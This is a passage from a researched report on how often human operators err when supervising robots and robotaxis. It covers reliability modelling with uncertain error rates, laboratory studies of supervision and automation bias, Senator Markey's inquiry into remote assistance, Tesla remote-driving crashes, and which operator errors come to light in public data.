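Verification is still useful despite this objection. In one case that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, model checking of a fault-tolerant circuit revealed a flaw in an earlier analysis and showed how small changes in the reliability of the circuit's parts affected the whole. The same kind of check can reveal whether a robot's safety depends heavily on its operator. If it does, most of the testing budget should go to measuring the operator's error rate. Researchers have also developed ways to model uncertainty about the operator.

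#### Error intervals

An engineer who doesn't know an error rate exactly can give the program a range. If the operator wrongly approves between 2 and 10 percent of requests, the chance of an unsafe action over 100 hazards is between about 4 and 18 percent. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call models with such ranges uncertain or robust Markov models. The table compares several assumptions about the operator in this example.

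| Assumed rate of wrong approvals | Chance of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | 9.5% |
| Between 4 and 6% | 8 to 11% |
| Between 2 and 10% | 4 to 18% |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0 to 87% |

The range for the rate of wrong approvals can come from a test. Eight wrong approvals in 160 staged hazards give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10 percent. With ten times as much data and the same share of errors, the interval narrows to about 4 to 6 percent.

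Calculations with intervals can be too pessimistic, because the usual algorithms let the unknown probability take a different value at every step. Suppose a car asks its operator two questions at a railway crossing. After "go" it drives onto the tracks, and after "stop" it halts there. If the operator says "go" with a fixed probability p, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of "go" followed by "stop" is p × (1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. The usual algorithms let p change between the questions, so they combine a 0.6 chance of "go" with a 0.6 chance of "stop" and return 36 percent. This figure is still a valid upper bound, and it is the right one for an operator whose behaviour changes between questions.

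Intervals can also be too optimistic if the model treats mistakes as independent when they are not. Suppose two operators must both approve every request, and each wrongly approves 5 percent. With independent mistakes, the chance of an unsafe action over 100 hazards is 0.5 percent. If the second operator repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance rises to 4.9 percent.

#### Sets of possible behaviour

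Feng and colleagues describe a compromise between assuming fixed probabilities and assuming the operator may do anything. If a checkpoint has three roads, the operator's habits are three probabilities that add up to 1. All possible habits form a triangle with a corner for each road. A model with fixed probabilities uses a single point in this triangle, and the worst-case model uses all of it. A designer who has observed several operators can instead use the area between their habits, which Feng and colleagues call an admissible operating region. The guarantee then covers any operator whose habits fall within that region.

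A larger region protects against more kinds of operator but makes the robot more cautious and the guarantee weaker. A region based on experienced staff may still exclude a new recruit.

#### Refinement from data

The model can also show which data would be most valuable. Feng and colleagues suggest finding the corner of the region that harms the mission most, collecting data on whether operators really behave that way, and shrinking the region if they don't.

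Suppose 80 percent of a robot's escalated hazards occur by day, when the operator wrongly approves between 1 and 3 percent, and 20 percent occur at night, when the range is 2 to 30 percent. The chance of an unsafe action over 100 hazards could be as high as 15 percent. If more daytime tests lower the upper limit on wrongful approvals by day from 3 to 2 percent, that maximum chance falls only to 14 percent. If night tests lower the upper limit at night from 30 to 10 percent, it falls to 8 percent, a larger reduction even though most of the hazards occur by day.

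Hajnorouzi and colleagues also propose refining the structure of the operator model. They would run the finished strategy with the full ACT-R driver, look for runs that violate the safety requirement, and add these to the data from which the simple model learns. Unlike narrowing the intervals, this could expose behaviour that nobody had thought to include. But they have not yet applied the procedure, and there is no proof that it would reach a final model. It can also find only errors that the simulated driver makes. The researchers suggest that the automation should keep comparing the driver's actions with its predictions during use, to detect when its model of the driver no longer fits.

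## How often do operators err in controlled studies?

Very few controlled experiments directly measure e, the error rate that a model of an operator needs, even though the researchers know the right answer and can count mistakes. Most record when people step in, how long they take, or how well the robot does afterwards.

### Expertise

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Each tunnel contained a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Until then they watched a recording, so everyone saw the same events. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from the waypoint to see how much more of the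 tunnel the robot covered.

The 11 novices stepped in earliest, usually before the planned failure. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting helped, as the robot explored significantly more after their waypoints than it did alone. After the novices' waypoints it did no better than alone, and some novices made it do worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed.

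The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because they appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent although each person contributed four. The comparison with the robot alone also uses only one recorded run per tunnel. Participants' confidence did not predict their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediates 4.2 and experienced participants 6.8.

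All 27 participants seem to have intervened in every tunnel, so the experiment can't show how often a supervisor overlooks a failing robot. It also doesn't measure how well people answer a robot's questions, because the robot never asked any. Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer a robot that asks questions.

### Catching the robot's mistakes

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) come closer to counting wrong approvals. Thirteen people used a remote robot arm to put three coloured objects into matching boxes in a set order. Under shared control, the person moved the arm near each object and the robot did the precise grasping and placing. Under supervisory control, the robot did everything, and the person confirmed or corrected its actions.

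The researchers made the robot fail on purpose, between one and three times in every six actions. It chose the wrong object or box, missed its grip, or put an object down in the wrong spot. Participants could correct a fault only before they confirmed the action. Five of 78 trials (6 percent) failed under shared control and seven of 78 (9 percent) under supervisory control. With so few failures, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 percent under shared control and from 4 to 18 percent under supervisory control, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

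A model requires an error rate per fault, which the study's design lets us estimate roughly. Each participant faced 12 planned faults under each kind of control, for a total of 312. If the person missed exactly one fault in each of the 12 failed trials, the error rate was 3.8 percent. This estimate is uncertain because a trial could also fail because of a mistake the person made while steering the arm by hand.

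In separate trials without faults, participants spent 48 percent of the time looking at the relevant parts of the screen under supervisory control, compared with 63 percent under shared control and 71 percent when they did everything themselves. Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best, and five still did when faults were frequent. People may therefore pay least attention under the arrangement they like most, and they have little reason to pay more when the robot rarely fails.

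An operator who notices a fault may still fail to correct it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they supervised a simulated arm that was learning three tasks. The researchers judged the corrections by training a reference controller for each task to estimate how far the arm was from finishing. By this standard, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, and about 30 percent of takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before.

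Some of these apparent errors may be differences in method. A person who grips an object from the left can score badly if the reference controller would grip it from the right, even if both grips work. The participants also steered with a small 3D mouse and saw the scene through two camera views. These figures describe direct control of a robot, and someone who steers clumsily might still answer a question about the same scene correctly.

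### Number of robots and time pressure

Operators can make mistakes when they divide their attention among too many vehicles, but also when they watch too few. In an experiment at Coventry University, 24 people monitored three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles, each shown as a video, for 15 minutes at a time. They had to spot vehicles that were stuck and pass them to another operator. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), they did best with five to seven vehicles. With three, they tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles that needed no help.

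The paper's abstract says people could manage nine vehicles for a while without a significant drop in performance, but IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, a press report on the experiment, says performance fell considerably at nine. The press report also gives an average response time of 13 seconds. These findings don't set a limit for a fleet like Waymo's, whose agents answer requests instead of watching every car.

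In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants answered requests for help from automated vehicles by guiding them through motorway roadworks. The participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote operation. One to four vehicles requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points, or chose from routes the system offered. The vehicles avoided collisions themselves but did not check whether a path led out of the roadworks.

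Participants missed more requests as the number of requests rose, and they missed the most when they had to draw paths. At the default zoom, drawing a path took at least ten inputs per vehicle, while choosing a route took three. With four vehicles, drawing paths required one input every 3 seconds, compared with one every 10 seconds for choosing routes.

Path quality declined when there was more than one vehicle. A measure of path error that corrects for the number of vehicles was 17 percent higher with two vehicles than with one, 34 percent higher with three and 25 percent higher with four. The total distance from the lane centre, one of the headline measures, was four times as high with four vehicles as with one. This overstates the decline because the total adds up all the vehicles, so it would have quadrupled even if every path had been equally good.

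The experiment can't separate workload from time pressure because the limit stayed at 120 seconds, whether people had one request to answer or four, which left 30 seconds for each. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, time pressure mattered so little that it got a weight of zero in the workload score. *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* reports how quickly people completed their tasks but leaves the quality of their decisions to future work. To find out how much haste worsens decisions, researchers would have to show people the same scenes with, say, 5, 10 and 30 seconds to answer.

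### Delay and poor visibility

Delay matters most in remote driving. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove a simulated car through a town with a delay of 50 or 150 milliseconds. They drove with the longer delay twice, once with a display that showed where the car would be 150 milliseconds later.

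| Condition | Crashes in 29 drives | Wrong turns in 29 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0 | 3 |
| 150 ms | 3 | 5 |
| 150 ms with predictive display | 3 | 2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Musicant and colleagues conclude that people tolerate such delays well. The crash data are too sparse to support that conclusion, since an experiment would need about 190 drives per condition to reliably tell a crash rate of 3 percent from one of 10 percent. Completion times and workload hardly changed, which is stronger evidence that drivers coped.

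Longer delays clearly make driving worse. In one experiment that Musicant and colleagues review, a 500-millisecond delay made drivers 30 percent slower and more than doubled how far they strayed from the intended path. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during a delay of that length.

These results don't apply to remote assistance because Colley and colleagues deliberately left delay out of their experiment. In remote assistance, the main danger of delay is that an answer may be outdated by the time it arrives.

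A remote assistant can also misjudge a scene that is hard to see. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested 37 people who assisted a simulated vehicle at a busy junction, with and without fog. They compared a driver's view with views from behind and above the vehicle, and no view was best in every situation. In some trials, the software drew boxes around relevant road users using other sensor data, and the boxes helped people compensate for the fog.

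In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants decided when a vehicle could make a difficult left turn. As in Austin, the vehicle went ahead on a remote person's answer. The boxes reduced collisions, so a fleet that adds them has to measure e again.

### Rare hazards and long monitoring

Faults were common in all these robot experiments. In the Coventry experiment, each vehicle had a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, so an operator with nine vehicles faced one nearly every minute. Lin and colleagues put a fault in every trial of their test of unreliable autonomy. By contrast, a fleet operator may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives.

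The best-known evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from baggage screening. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched simulated X-ray images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. This is the shift in threshold that signal detection theory predicts. The effect probably runs in the same direction for robot operators, but its size may differ because a robot's request for help already warns the operator that something may be wrong, while a baggage screener gets no such warning.

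Attention can also fade during long monitoring, even if hazards don't become rarer. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR*, a paper on mental workload, notes that boredom and drowsiness also raise the risk of error in quiet control rooms, and gives examples from shipping and nuclear power.

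The same paper reports that human error plays a part in 65 to 96 percent of accidents at sea. This is a share of accidents, though it is sometimes mistaken for an error rate. If a crew made one serious error in 10,000 decisions and every accident followed from such an error, the share would be 100 percent even though the error rate was 0.01 percent.

None of the robot experiments above lasted long enough to measure a decline in attention over a working shift. The Coventry participants watched for 15 minutes at a time, and Colley and colleagues' trials lasted at most two minutes. Fading attention is probably a bigger problem for supervisors who watch continuously than for remote assistants who wait for a request, because the request alerts them when they need to look.

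### Reliance on the machine's suggestion

People often follow a machine's assessment of its own situation. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports further results from the Coventry experiment. Participants intervened 92 percent of the time when a vehicle asked for help and held back 94 percent of the time when it did not. These figures measure agreement with the vehicle's message, so the remaining 8 and 6 percent are not error rates. Some vehicles were stuck but did not ask for help, and a participant who left one of them alone could be counted as agreeing with the vehicle despite making the wrong decision.

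The vehicles also showed an amber border after ten seconds at a standstill to indicate that the stop was expected to be temporary. When Bogg and Birrell removed this signal, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to overlook more stuck vehicles. The border seems to have reassured participants, which prevented needless interventions but also some useful ones. The effect may be partly due to timing, because the researchers removed the signal only from a vehicle's last event in a session.

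The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, even without new information (the correlation was 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions involved vehicles that had stopped to let passengers in or out, and these stops were often longer than others. Participants could not see the passengers, so they could not tell a slow boarding from a fault.

To measure wrong approvals, researchers have to include bad suggestions and count how often people accept them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes six experiments well suited to this, in which people judged a machine's proposals, for example for unmanned vehicles or air traffic control. In a small pilot in *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, people approved all 14 robot plans written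 by language models, after software had filtered out some kinds of error. The pilot measured time and workload, so its results don't show whether anyone would have rejected a bad plan.

Aviation research suggests that the effect can be large. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of the students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without an aid. The students were not pilots, but an operator who sees a robot's preferred answer on the screen is similarly tempted to rely on the machine. In the grocery-shelf experiment, people who trusted the robot also rarely interrupted it, even in hard trials.

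### The figure of 95 percent

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin use an informal figure of 95 percent for human accuracy but have no data of their own to support it. They say it probably comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how everyday situations continue.

Human error rates vary from person to person even on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs. The best-known result is an error rate of about 5 percent, from one trained person who had five guesses per photograph. A second person, who labelled fewer photographs, got 12 percent wrong. Neither had to interpret delayed video or decide whether a car should move, as a robot's operator may have to.

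Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin argue that such figures may understate people's reliability, because people can often notice and correct a mistake. Their argument is reasonable for a robot that sorts waste slowly and can put an object back, but much weaker for a car that drives off as soon as it gets an answer.

To support a claim that a robot's operators are right 95 percent of the time, researchers would have to specify the question, the screen, the time limit and the operators' training. They would also need independently checked answers to cases the robot really escalated, and they would have to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Estimating a 5 percent error rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 independent answers.

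But answers from the same operator are not independent. Suppose 20 operators give 90 answers each, and the correlation between any two answers from the same operator is 0.05. The 1,800 answers contain as much information as 330 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 2.4 percentage points. Recruiting more operators would narrow the margin faster than asking the same ones more questions.

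### What a model can use

Comparisons within an experiment transfer to real fleets better than its absolute rates, which depend on the task, as the table shows. Fleet operators will probably also choose a route faster than they can draw one, and probably miss more hazards when hazards are rare. A designer can use such results to decide which conditions to test and whether to raise or lower an estimate.

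| Laboratory result | Closest quantity in a model | Main obstacle to using it |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.8% of planned faults missed (Lin and colleagues) | Wrong approvals | Every trial contained a fault |
| 8% of explicit requests not acted on (Bogg and Birrell) | Requests that end in the fallback | Participants passed vehicles on and did not answer questions |
| 30% of takeovers lost ground (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | Errors in direct control | Some other valid methods count as errors |
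| 3 crashes in 29 drives at 150 ms (Musicant and colleagues) | Failures in remote driving | Too few crashes, untrained drivers |

None of these figures measures e for a robot that asks questions when it is uncertain. The researchers chose the difficult moments, which may be easier or harder for an operator than the cases a real robot escalates.

Controlled studies can overstate or understate error rates. Students and other novices lack the training of professional operators, which probably inflates the rates. But volunteers know that someone is recording their performance, and they only have to concentrate for about an hour, which may lower the rates. Short sessions also hide the effects of fatigue and practice.

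The bias most likely to make a system look safer than it is comes from showing operators faults more often than they would see them on the job. Frequent faults keep operators suspicious, so experiments tend to show too few wrong approvals and too many wrong refusals. If operators miss 3.8 percent of faults in the laboratory, and the rarity of faults at work changes their threshold as much as it did in the baggage experiment, they would miss about 21 percent at work. For the robot that meets 100 hazards and escalates 2 percent of them, this would raise the chance of an unsafe action from about 7 to 34 percent.

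## What do robotaxi fleets show about remote operators' errors?

Unlike the laboratory studies, robotaxi companies have trained operators who work full shifts and handle a steady stream of requests from real vehicles. They are well placed to measure the operator error rate, e, but they publish only crash reports and general descriptions of how their staff work.

Most of these descriptions exist because a US senator asked for them. On 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent 14 questions each to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora. The questions covered how often operators step in, where they work, what licences they hold, how long messages take, and any crashes or near misses that remote help contributed to. Markey's staff assessed the answers in a March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

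### How often operators step in

All seven companies withheld the number of interventions, but their responses differed. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that companies don't measure interventions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that competitors could use the figure to judge its engineering progress, and Tesla didn't answer the question.

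Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions were about unusual static obstacles. Now about 6 percent are, which Motional presents as a sign of progress. But these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. For every 100 interactions in 2022, there would now be about 11 if the number about other things had stayed at ten, or 1,500 if the number about static obstacles had stayed at 90.

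An older dispute shows that a company's intervention figures can depend on what it counts. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo operator said he had to step in about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. A disengagement occurs when the automation hands over control or someone switches it off. Both numbers could be right if most of the operator's interventions did not count as disengagements, but Markey's staff found no clear explanation for the difference.

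The companies and the senator also disagree about what the number of help requests would mean. Markey's office argues that frequent requests would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. Waymo replies in its letter that the raw number is "not material" to how well its software drives, partly because the cars often ask for help when they could safely proceed without it. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Answering that requires both the help rate and the error rate.

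The companies disclosed even less when asked about crashes and near misses. Motional wrote that remote help had never caused or contributed to one. Aurora and May Mobility replied that their operators cannot drive the vehicles, but this doesn't answer the question, since bad advice can also contribute to a crash. Waymo called the information confidential. Its letter is dated five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, though an illegal pass without a crash may not have counted as a near miss. Tesla did not answer this question either, and by then two of its cars had crashed under remote control.

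### Delay

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked for the total time from a vehicle's request to an operator's first action, and from the operator's input to the vehicle's response. Most of the figures it received cover only the time a signal takes to travel one way. The table shows the one-way delays in the office's report, several of which come from correspondence with its staff rather than the published letters.

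| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

Markey's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

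In remote driving, both the video and the steering command arrive late. If each is delayed by 150 milliseconds, the car responds at least 0.3 seconds after an event, plus the driver's reaction time. In 0.3 seconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph.

When remote operators give advice, their thinking time can add much more delay than the network does. If an operator takes five seconds to reply and decides from the first picture without looking again, the reply rests on a view 5.3 seconds old from a US centre and 5.5 seconds old from the Philippines. A pedestrian walks more than 7 metres in either time. If the operator watches the live video until they click, the view is only 0.3 or 0.5 seconds old. Whether the operator keeps watching can therefore matter far more than whether they work in the US or the Philippines.

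Typical delays also don't show how long the worst ones are. May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual delay, and Waymo published only medians, so half of its messages take longer than the figures in the table. Several companies told the senator that their vehicles stop safely if the connection becomes too poor, but that protects the vehicle only if it can find a safe place to stop without help.

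### Location, licences and shifts

Waymo is the only one of the seven with operators overseas. About half of its remote assistance staff work in two cities in the Philippines, while a specialist team for collisions and other emergencies works only in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says overseas staffing adds delay and exposes the operation to foreign laws and cyberattacks. Waymo argues in its letter that the network route matters more than distance, since its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. This is a fair point about the US centres, but the Philippine ones are 100 milliseconds slower each way.

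Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo responds that it trains these operators in local US road rules. All operators at the other companies hold US licences, except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a disability.

A driving licence is only indirect evidence that someone can judge a school bus through a camera, because the test covers general driving. An operator in Michigan gave the wrong answer in Austin, but one error isn't enough to show which centre is more accurate. Waymo could find out from its own records, because it scores its operators on correctness. It would have to compare the centres on the same types of request, since the emergency team handles the hardest ones.

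Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. All three companies describe measures against fatigue in their letters, but none reports whether errors increase towards the end of a shift.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla told the senator that its operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a much narrower tool, which lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has used the tool only in training.

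Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove that car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

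The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla began its service there. The car had stopped on a dead-end street and needed help to get out. It moved onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator tried to recover it. Electrek reports property damage but no injuries, and the car didn't need to be towed.

Two more cases followed in August, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek article. In Dallas, an operator steering a car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Playtech.ro's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* reports that none of the five crashes injured anyone.

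The published descriptions do not explain why the operators misjudged these manoeuvres. Electrek points to network delay, limited awareness of the surroundings and the lack of physical feel for the car. These are plausible, but Tesla has published no delay figures, and a driver in the seat might also have missed a hidden stump. The 10 mph limit probably reduced the damage, because a car's kinetic energy rises steeply with speed and is about 20 times higher at 9 mph than at 2 mph.

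These crashes are also a poor measure of e, because the remote operators were steering the cars rather than answering questions. In the first two, a person in the car asked for help, so it is unclear whether the robot had escalated anything itself.

### The missing denominator

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is because Tesla files these reports only after a collision. They leave out the interventions that went well, and Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate without those.

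To see how much the total matters, suppose Tesla had 20 cars on the road for the roughly 300 days between the first crash and the Houston one, or about 6,000 car-days. Twenty is a reasonable assumption for such a small service, since a public tracker that Electrek cites counted about 26 active cars in three Texas cities in mid-2026. The table shows the crash rate if remote operators drove each car rarely or often.

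| How often an operator drove each car | Total interventions | Crashes per intervention | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 200 days | 30 | 10% | 2–27% |
| Once in 20 days | 300 | 1% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Once in 2 days | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.02–0.29% |
| Five times a day | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.002–0.03% |

The three crashes could mean that one remote manoeuvre in ten fails, or one in 10,000, depending on the total number of manoeuvres, which is unknown. Even with a known total, the small number of crashes would leave the upper end of each interval about 14 times the lower end. The unknown total changes the rate by a factor of 1,000. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, which makes the bottom row unlikely but doesn't help to choose among the others.

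A crash rate would also understate how often operators make mistakes, because most mistakes do not end in a crash. If one serious misjudgement in 50 leads to a crash, three crashes imply 150 misjudgements. In the row with 3,000 interventions, operators would then have erred in 5 percent of them, although only 0.1 percent ended in a crash.

For Waymo, the gap between known and actual errors could be far larger. If its operators answered one question for every ten rides, they would give about 2 million answers a year at 400,000 rides a week. A 1 percent error rate would then mean about 20,000 wrong answers a year. Most would probably have no visible effect beyond, for instance, a car waiting a little longer than necessary. The one well-documented wrong answer in Austin is compatible with an error rate of 1 percent, and with rates far above or below it.

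### Which errors come to light

NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a remote operator's error under it unless a crash results. Without a crash, the data won't show that an operator wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus, left it blocking a lane for ten minutes, answered too late, or blocked a safe action.

The wrong answer in Austin came to light where other people were also keeping records. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the city's school district documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the 2025 school year. The same mistake at an ordinary junction would be much less likely to reach an investigator, so known cases overrepresent places where someone is watching.

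Even when there is a crash, the operator's part in it can be hard to find. Tesla redacted the written descriptions in its crash reports as confidential business information until May 2026. The public learned that the July and January crashes involved remote driving only when Tesla released those descriptions, because it had not marked either case in the field for who was driving. The Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 reports to use that field's entry for a remote operator.

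That entry also doesn't capture remote assistance well. A car that follows bad advice is still driving itself, so a company could correctly report that no remote person was driving. The operator's answer would appear only if the company chose to mention it in the description. Zoox told the senator that its crash reports would include any role its remote staff had played, where applicable. If other companies leave this out, their records will look better than Zoox's even if their operators are no more reliable.

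Further cases could go unrecorded because of connection failures. In June 2026, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether the automatic data collection for Tesla's driver-assistance system misses crashes when a car has no connection (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Such a gap would matter even more for remote operation, where the lost connection may itself have caused the error.

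### What a useful disclosure would contain

The companies already collect much of the necessary information. Waymo logs every interaction between an operator and a car, May Mobility records its operators' screens, and Tesla has trained staff review random help requests to check whether the operator acted correctly. An outsider would need four sets of figures:

- **Escalations:** how many requests the vehicles sent, how many they resolved themselves before anyone replied, and how many a person answered.
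- **Wrong answers:** the results of a random audit, with wrong approvals and wrong refusals counted separately.
- **Delays:** the time from request to usable answer, including the slowest 1 percent of cases as well as the median.
- **Overruled answers:** how often the vehicle rejected an operator's answer, and how often it was right to do so.

Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves, so the operators' error rate should be calculated only from the requests that operators answer. Suppose a fleet sends 100,000 requests, operators answer 20,000, and 200 of those answers are wrong. The operators' error rate is 1 percent, but dividing by all requests would give 0.2 percent, a fifth of the true rate.

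The audit has to sample operators' answers at random to estimate their error rate. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that its operators could have handled better and turns them into training exercises. This is a sensible way to improve, but it can't produce an error rate because the reviewers look for bad cases. If auditors check 1,000 random answers and find ten wrong, the estimated error rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The auditors also need better evidence than the operator had, such as the car's full sensor recording, or they may repeat the operator's mistake.

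How a company treats mistakes can distort its error figures. When an operator makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining. An operator who fears this may refuse safe actions to avoid wrongly approving an unsafe one, and will have little reason to report an error that nobody noticed. Counting wrong refusals separately would reveal this overcaution, and random audits can find errors that operators don't report.

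The companies' objection about trade secrets is strongest for the number of escalations, which could reveal how quickly their software is improving, and much weaker for the error rate. Competitors could not work out from "ten wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000" how many questions the fleet asked. The companies could give the totals to a regulator in confidence. Waymo objected to putting them in a letter that might become public without legal protection.

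Independent audits have so far checked whether companies follow good procedures, which they can do even if their operators often misread a scene. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme, including its training and daily operations, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice document. Waymo's letter includes no measured error rate from that audit.

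### Rules since March 2026

When Markey published his findings, he asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but can add new risks without proper oversight.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also promised a bill with standards for operators' location, delay and qualifications, as well as "robust reporting requirements". The office's 16 June list of his work on vehicle safety included his investigation of remote operators but no such bill. An earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Mandate AV Companies Report Traffic Safety Data* (2026). The mileage data would allow fairer comparisons between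 fleets, and the stoppage data would include some cases where operators answered late or not at all. Neither would show how many questions operators answered or how many they got wrong.

Federal rules cover the remote staff of one company, Zoox. NHTSA granted it an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. This suggests that the regulator could attach similar conditions to other permissions, although most robotaxis don't need such an exemption.

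State rules mainly concern who may work as a remote operator. Florida requires remote operators to work in the United States and hold a driving licence, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. California sets training requirements, and Nuro reports that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based operators before adding them to the company's permits. In February, Markey's office found no state or federal law that explicitly required remote operators to be sober at work, though the companies have their own bans and drug tests.

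The official inquiry most likely to produce new evidence is NHTSA's query into Waymo's fix for cars illegally passing school buses. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times. Waymo's logs should show which of the cars that illegally passed a bus had sent a question to a remote operator, and what the operator answered. Even with a complete list of these cases, the regulator could not calculate an error rate without also counting the school bus questions that operators answered correctly.

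## What keeps the system safe when the operator's answer is wrong?

A company that counts every wrong answer still has to keep those answers from hurting anyone. As a first safeguard, the robot can compare each answer with its own sensor data before it moves.

### The robot's own check

The fifth finding in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But in the published letters, only six of the seven companies write that the vehicle can refuse or override an unsafe suggestion. Tesla's letter sets limits on remote driving but doesn't promise that the car will reject a bad instruction. None of the companies reports how often its vehicles have rejected an answer.

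Markey's office contrasts these claims with the Austin incident and asks why the car followed unsafe guidance. The companies' examples suggest a reason. Motional's vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in its planned path. Waymo's letter links to a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. In both cases the vehicle detects the hazard itself. The car in Austin requested help because it was unsure about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for overruling an operator who seemed sure.

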